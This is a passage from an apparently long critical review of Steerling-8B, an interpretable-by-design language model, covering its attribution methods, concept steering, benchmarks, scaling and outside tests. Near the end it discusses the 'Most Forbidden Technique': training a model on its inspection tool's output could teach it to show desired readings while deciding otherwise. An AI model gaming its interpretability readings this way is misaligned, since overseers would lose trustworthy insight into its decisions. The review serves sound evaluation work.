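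score = (1/S) Σ (T_word − T_mask) · ∇logit

Here ∇logit is the gradient of the logit with respect to the token's numbers at each step. Starting from a mask is better than starting from zeros because masks appeared throughout the model's training. But training included only masks and words, never a blend of 40% mask and 60% "landlord", so Madsen and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the whole path as states the model was trained on.

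How much the untrained blends matter depends on whether one word or all the words move along the path, which their formula doesn't specify. If only one word moves, the score is mathematically guaranteed, with enough steps, to equal the difference between the model's results with the word and with the mask, however the model behaves in between. If all the words move together, as in the usual form of the method, only the total across words has that guarantee, so the model's behaviour on the blends affects how much credit each word gets. Masking one word and running the model again would avoid the problem.

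The program computes concept attribution directly from the logit sum. For each chunk of output, it adds up a concept's contributions to the logits of the tokens the model produced. This explains only the last step, from internal state to logits. To trace the step before that, Ismail and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to a concept's activation, which estimates which prompt words activated the concept. A large contribution can also be irrelevant to the choice of word. If a concept adds 5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, the probabilities stay the same, but the concept could still rank first in the attribution.

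Training-data attribution works by search. When the annotator labelled the corpus, it computed 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion chunks, and Guide Labs saved them. To explain a chunk of output, the program averages Steerling-8B's internal states over that chunk, which gives 4,096 numbers. A small network called a transducer converts these into 1,024, and the program looks for the training chunks whose saved numbers are most similar.

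Madsen and colleagues state that such a search is meaningful when similarity reflects the model's own representation, and that this is guaranteed if the search uses the encoder that feeds the model's predictions. Their system doesn't meet that condition because the stored numbers come from a different model, and they trained the transducer to reproduce the numbers that model would assign to the same chunk. A perfect transducer would therefore return the same passages as a search that never used Steerling-8B's internal state. Those passages may still help someone check a fact, but they offer little evidence of how Steerling-8B produced it.

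Wang and Adebayo estimated training data's influence on smaller models in 2023. Madsen and colleagues consider the necessary calculations intractable at Steerling-8B's scale, so they explicitly make no claim of causation. Guide Labs was less careful in its February 2026 announcement, promising to trace output to the training data that "drove the output".

### Steering

To steer towards a concept, the program scales the concept's direction to length one, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds it to the internal state. It does this at every layer from a chosen one onwards, and only at positions that are still masked. Nguyen (2026) explains in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the steering effect therefore fades as the block fills up, which helps preserve the quality of the text. In his demonstration, the model continued the prompt "Things to know before you start" with instructions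 for installing PC games on a Mac. He then used the same prompt while steering the model towards five other subjects.

The same strength affects some concepts more than others, so Madsen and colleagues adjust it for each one:

γ = τ / peak

Here peak is the most that one unit of the direction raises any token's logit, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If the peak for "Planetary moons" were 0.5 and τ were 10, γ would be 20.

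The push passes through further layers before it reaches the concept module, so the logit sum doesn't predict its full effect. An edit inside the module is more predictable. Changing an activation by Δk changes the logit by Δk times Kᵢ · W_y, provided the program keeps the old residual. If it recalculated the residual, the new residual would cancel the edit.

Nguyen used this kind of edit to suppress concepts in February 2026, removing a concept's entire contribution at the concept layer. The method in the August report instead combines a negative push with a change to the logits. Simply subtracting the concept's direction lowers the logits of tokens that point the same way but raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. When the team subtracted a concept about academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The team now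 subtracts only where the concept would have raised a token's logit. The unknown concepts, the residual and other known concepts may still carry information about the suppressed subject.

The main training run did not include steering like this, so the team added steering exercises to mid-training, in four short phases on about 400 million tokens with concept labels attached to individual tokens. The training program adds a concept's direction at the tokens that express it, and two extra losses train the model to respond. One raises the concept's activation, and the other raises the combined probability of words that are much more common in chunks with that label than in the corpus as a whole. Because the model is trained to produce a concept's typical vocabulary, a steered passage full of words about moons could partly reflect that training rather than a broader grasp of the subject.

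## What the tests of Steerling-8B show

Guide Labs itself made nearly all the measurements of Steerling-8B. Two outside trials from March 2026 add some evidence about the model's concepts and steering.

### Performance on standard benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared the base model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. These include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage). Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. The other six averaged about 57.8%, with individual averages ranging from 48.2% for Meta's LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B.

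Madsen and colleagues stress that all six other models took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train as Steerling-8B, but they also write that it beats models trained on comparable budgets. These statements can't both be true of the same six models. They took the other models' scores from published reports, so the test conditions differ. For example, OLMo 2 scored 79.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge while every other model scored between 46% and 53%, probably because the test format was different.

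The gap widened after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with about 45.4% for five peer models, and beat only LLaMA2 7B. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 44.6%, compared with 68.4% for LLaMA3 8B.

The six peer models are also old, with none newer than early 2025. Meta released LLaMA2 in 2023 and LLaMA3 in 2024. The Steerling-8B base model performs about as well as small open models from 2023. It has no close equivalent among interpretable models, since *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

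### Faults in the main training run

Some of the shortfall has little to do with interpretability. The main training run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. Scores on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, began to fall around the midpoint, and the MMLU score dropped about a quarter from its peak.

Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% during the run and left the model little text to work from. To test this, they continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens under two schedules. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with masking rates spread evenly, but fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because the two runs differed only in the schedule.

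They also found that only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion training tokens were mathematics or code, that the known and unknown concepts had begun to overlap, and that the model did not respond reliably to steering. Mid-training, with more mathematics and code and an even spread of masking rates, raised the MMLU score to 46.4% and the GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%. Coding stayed weak, with the HumanEval score rising only from 4.9% to 8.5%.

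The team had tried the masking schedule on a model with about one billion parameters, where it slightly improved validation loss (the error on text held back from training). In the full run, validation loss stayed roughly level while MMLU fell. This is a reason to be cautious about the company's scaling study, which measures capability only by validation loss.

### The cost of the concept module

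The study covers four families of models: left-to-right models and block-diffusion models like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept module. For each family, Madsen and colleagues set four compute budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and estimated the lowest loss that budget could buy. They then fitted a power law, in which C is compute and L is the lowest loss:

L = a · C^α

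A more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Type of model | α without the module | α with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Block diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Ten times the compute cuts the loss of diffusion models by about 11% without the concept module and 15% with it. Taken literally, with enough compute the models with the module would reach a lower loss than those without it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling exponents, not a penalty that grows with scale. But if the module raised the loss by a fixed percentage, the exponent α would be the same with and without it.

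Madsen and colleagues don't believe the steeper slope would last. The concept list is the same size for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Small models with the module therefore do unusually badly, which exaggerates the improvement with scale. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the slopes can't show what penalty remains in a large model.

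The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget.

To forecast its loss, they fitted a second formula to the small models, with separate terms for the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D:

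L = E + A/Pᵖ + B/D^q

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 10% lower than forecast. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, and a simple power law was off by 0.47. The estimate of E, 1.94, is much less certain, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

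The forecast only covers models that have the module, so it doesn't show how much the module lowers performance. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the module, and Madsen and colleagues report no such control. Their models without the module only go up to 5 billion parameters and 10²⁰ operations, so the claim that the module lowers performance only slightly at Steerling-8B's size is an extrapolation. The benchmark comparison can't replace the control because the other models also differ in data and training method.

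### How much the concepts account for

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability through training:

| Measure | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

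The concept loss is weak evidence that the model can detect concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one chunk of text. In a test on held-out chunks, the company's annotator assigned about eight concepts to each chunk. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs reported better evidence in its February announcement, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that, given one passage with a concept and one without, the model scores the passage with the concept higher about 96% of the time.

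Mid-training reduced the independence loss, which measures overlap between known and unknown concepts, but instruction tuning raised it well above its starting point. Clarity uses the instruction-tuned version. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may differ more between an assistant's answer and the surrounding text than between parts of an ordinary document, but they haven't tested this.

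Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale, and all four measures did improve with compute in the small models. The mid-trained model's independence loss of 1.55 is much less clear evidence, because their two forecasts for it disagree. It is better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on compute alone, which is the comparison they emphasise. But it is much worse than the 0.62 predicted by their other formula, which treats parameters and tokens separately and fits the small models more closely.

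Concept contribution counts known and unknown concepts together, and Madsen and colleagues don't give the share for known concepts alone. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, the software engineer Morishige (2026) ran the base model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that known concepts accounted for 7–18% per token, while unknown concepts made up the majority. The test used one short sentence with no masked words, but training fits the known concepts at masked positions, so the share in generated text could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that much of the 87.6% could come from concepts that nobody labelled in advance.

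Some of the unknown concepts can be named after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Naming them this way is post-hoc interpretation, much like naming the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the company still relies on post-hoc interpretation for part of its model.

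The residual may matter much more while a model is learning than afterwards. In February, Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters and no residual, its loss stayed well above the comparison model's. Its HellaSwag score levelled off at about 31%, while the comparison model's reached 36%. Guessing gives 25%. Both results can be true because Steerling-8B's training randomly blanked out the residual, so the model had already learned to predict without it.

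### Whether people recognise the concepts

A Mistral language model produced the alignment scores in the table from each concept's name, its description and the tokens whose logits the concept raises most. The same model tagged the sampled text and named the concepts, so a human check is especially useful.

For that check, Madsen and colleagues first gave nine people lists of words for 100 concepts. They chose words that were unusually common in text carrying the concept's label, using this ratio:

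lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that makes up 1% of the text about a concept but 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100. The participants wrote their own name for the concept without seeing the official one, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The official names averaged 3.98 and other participants' names 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them, so participants were not simply approving any plausible name.

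This is good evidence that a language model can name these word lists at least as well as people can. It is weaker evidence about the full list of more than 33,000 concepts, since many of the word lists were unclear even to people. The study also tested names against labelled text, not Steerling-8B's activations, so it can't show that the model uses a concept the way its name suggests.

### Steering against prompting

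To test steering, Madsen and colleagues had the model write 128-token continuations for 72 randomly chosen concepts. The Mistral model scored each continuation twice from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. To test prompting, the team put the concept's name and description before the text.

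| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but damaged the writing, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strongly the team steered. After mid-training, steering improved, but it scored only about as well as prompting had before. Madsen and colleagues don't report a score for prompting after mid-training. It probably improved too, because the model had become better at most tasks.

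The steering exercises helped, but a sizeable part of the improvement came from ordinary training. In a shorter trial, 10 billion tokens of mid-training raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.088 without the exercises and to 1.189 with them, while other benchmark scores barely changed. An earlier test by Nguyen, on 100 concepts, gave a combined score of 0.997 but had no prompting baseline.

Morishige steered a prompt about renting an apartment towards landlord and tenant law. At a steering strength of 2, the answer moved from location and schools to unpaid rent and eviction. At 3 or more, the text became repeated tokens.

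### Suppressing harmful answers

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a more practical use, reducing harmful answers. The company took prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation from a public dataset, suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, and copied in the concept activations from a refusal. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%.

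The company says the intervention beat fine-tuning a model on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model, so the result could reflect the difference in models as well as the difference in methods. The company also doesn't report how often harmless prompts are refused, which matters because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers. Someone still has to decide which prompts should trigger the intervention. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has "only begun to stress-test its reliability".

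### An outside test on medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct serious mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of these hazards, or 35%.

They then looked for the 20 concepts most associated with correct detection in each kind of case and replaced their activations with fixed values. Of the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician, the model had caught 47 and missed 85. Oddly, the best of the main settings was to switch the hazard concepts off. This corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

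Much of this could be chance, because Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling. The model caught 36% of the physician-written hazards. If every answer were a fresh draw with a 36% chance of success, a second attempt would correct 36% of the misses and spoil 64% of the correct answers. With random concepts switched off, the model corrected 31% of the misses and spoiled 62% of the correct answers. The test may therefore show more about how unstable a base model's answers are than about its concepts. Basu and colleagues also overwrote activations in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues steered by adding a concept's direction at several layers.

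A post-hoc method did better on another model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a direction calculated from the model's internal states corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Basu and colleagues calculated that direction from the same cases they tested it on, which probably inflates the result. Even so, their study does not support the idea that built-in concepts make a model's mistakes easier to correct.

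### Do the concepts drive the answers?

The forum post on GreaterWrong calls Guide Labs' method an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". In AI safety discussions, the term means training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it, which may teach the model to produce the desired readings while making its decisions some other way. Steerling-8B's training rewards the model for activating the concept "Planetary moons" in a passage about moons, whether or not the concept influenced its choice of next word.

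The tests support part of the company's answer. Concepts feed into the logits, and steering towards them raised the concept score from 0.033 to 1.072 before the model had any training in steering. The alignment score had also reached 3.73 by then, although the loss that matches activations to labels doesn't teach the model which words each concept should favour. The link between concepts and words depends on feeding the correct labels into the output layer during training. When Madsen and colleagues phased this out early in a small model, the alignment score stopped rising near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when they kept doing it half the time.

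These results show that concept directions can push the output towards words that fit the concept, but not that concepts determine the model's ordinary answers. Earlier layers may have determined an answer before the concept module. Basu and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing concepts and checking whether the decision changed, but their answers were too noisy to be conclusive.

Concept leakage is a separate problem, in which a concept does affect the output but carries information its label omits, as with the "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender. The Clarity demonstration may be a real case of leakage, since suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made a description gender-neutral.

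Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger, but one of their main protections, replacing the model's own activations with correct labels, ends during mid-training and isn't used in instruction tuning. Alignment did not fall as a result, which is somewhat reassuring, but the alignment score only covers the tokens a concept raises most and could easily miss a smaller effect on "he" and "she". The independence loss compares known concepts with unknown ones, so it can't detect extra information inside a known concept either. Madsen and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as checking whether the strength of the "sports" activation predicts the gender of the people in passages that are all about sports.
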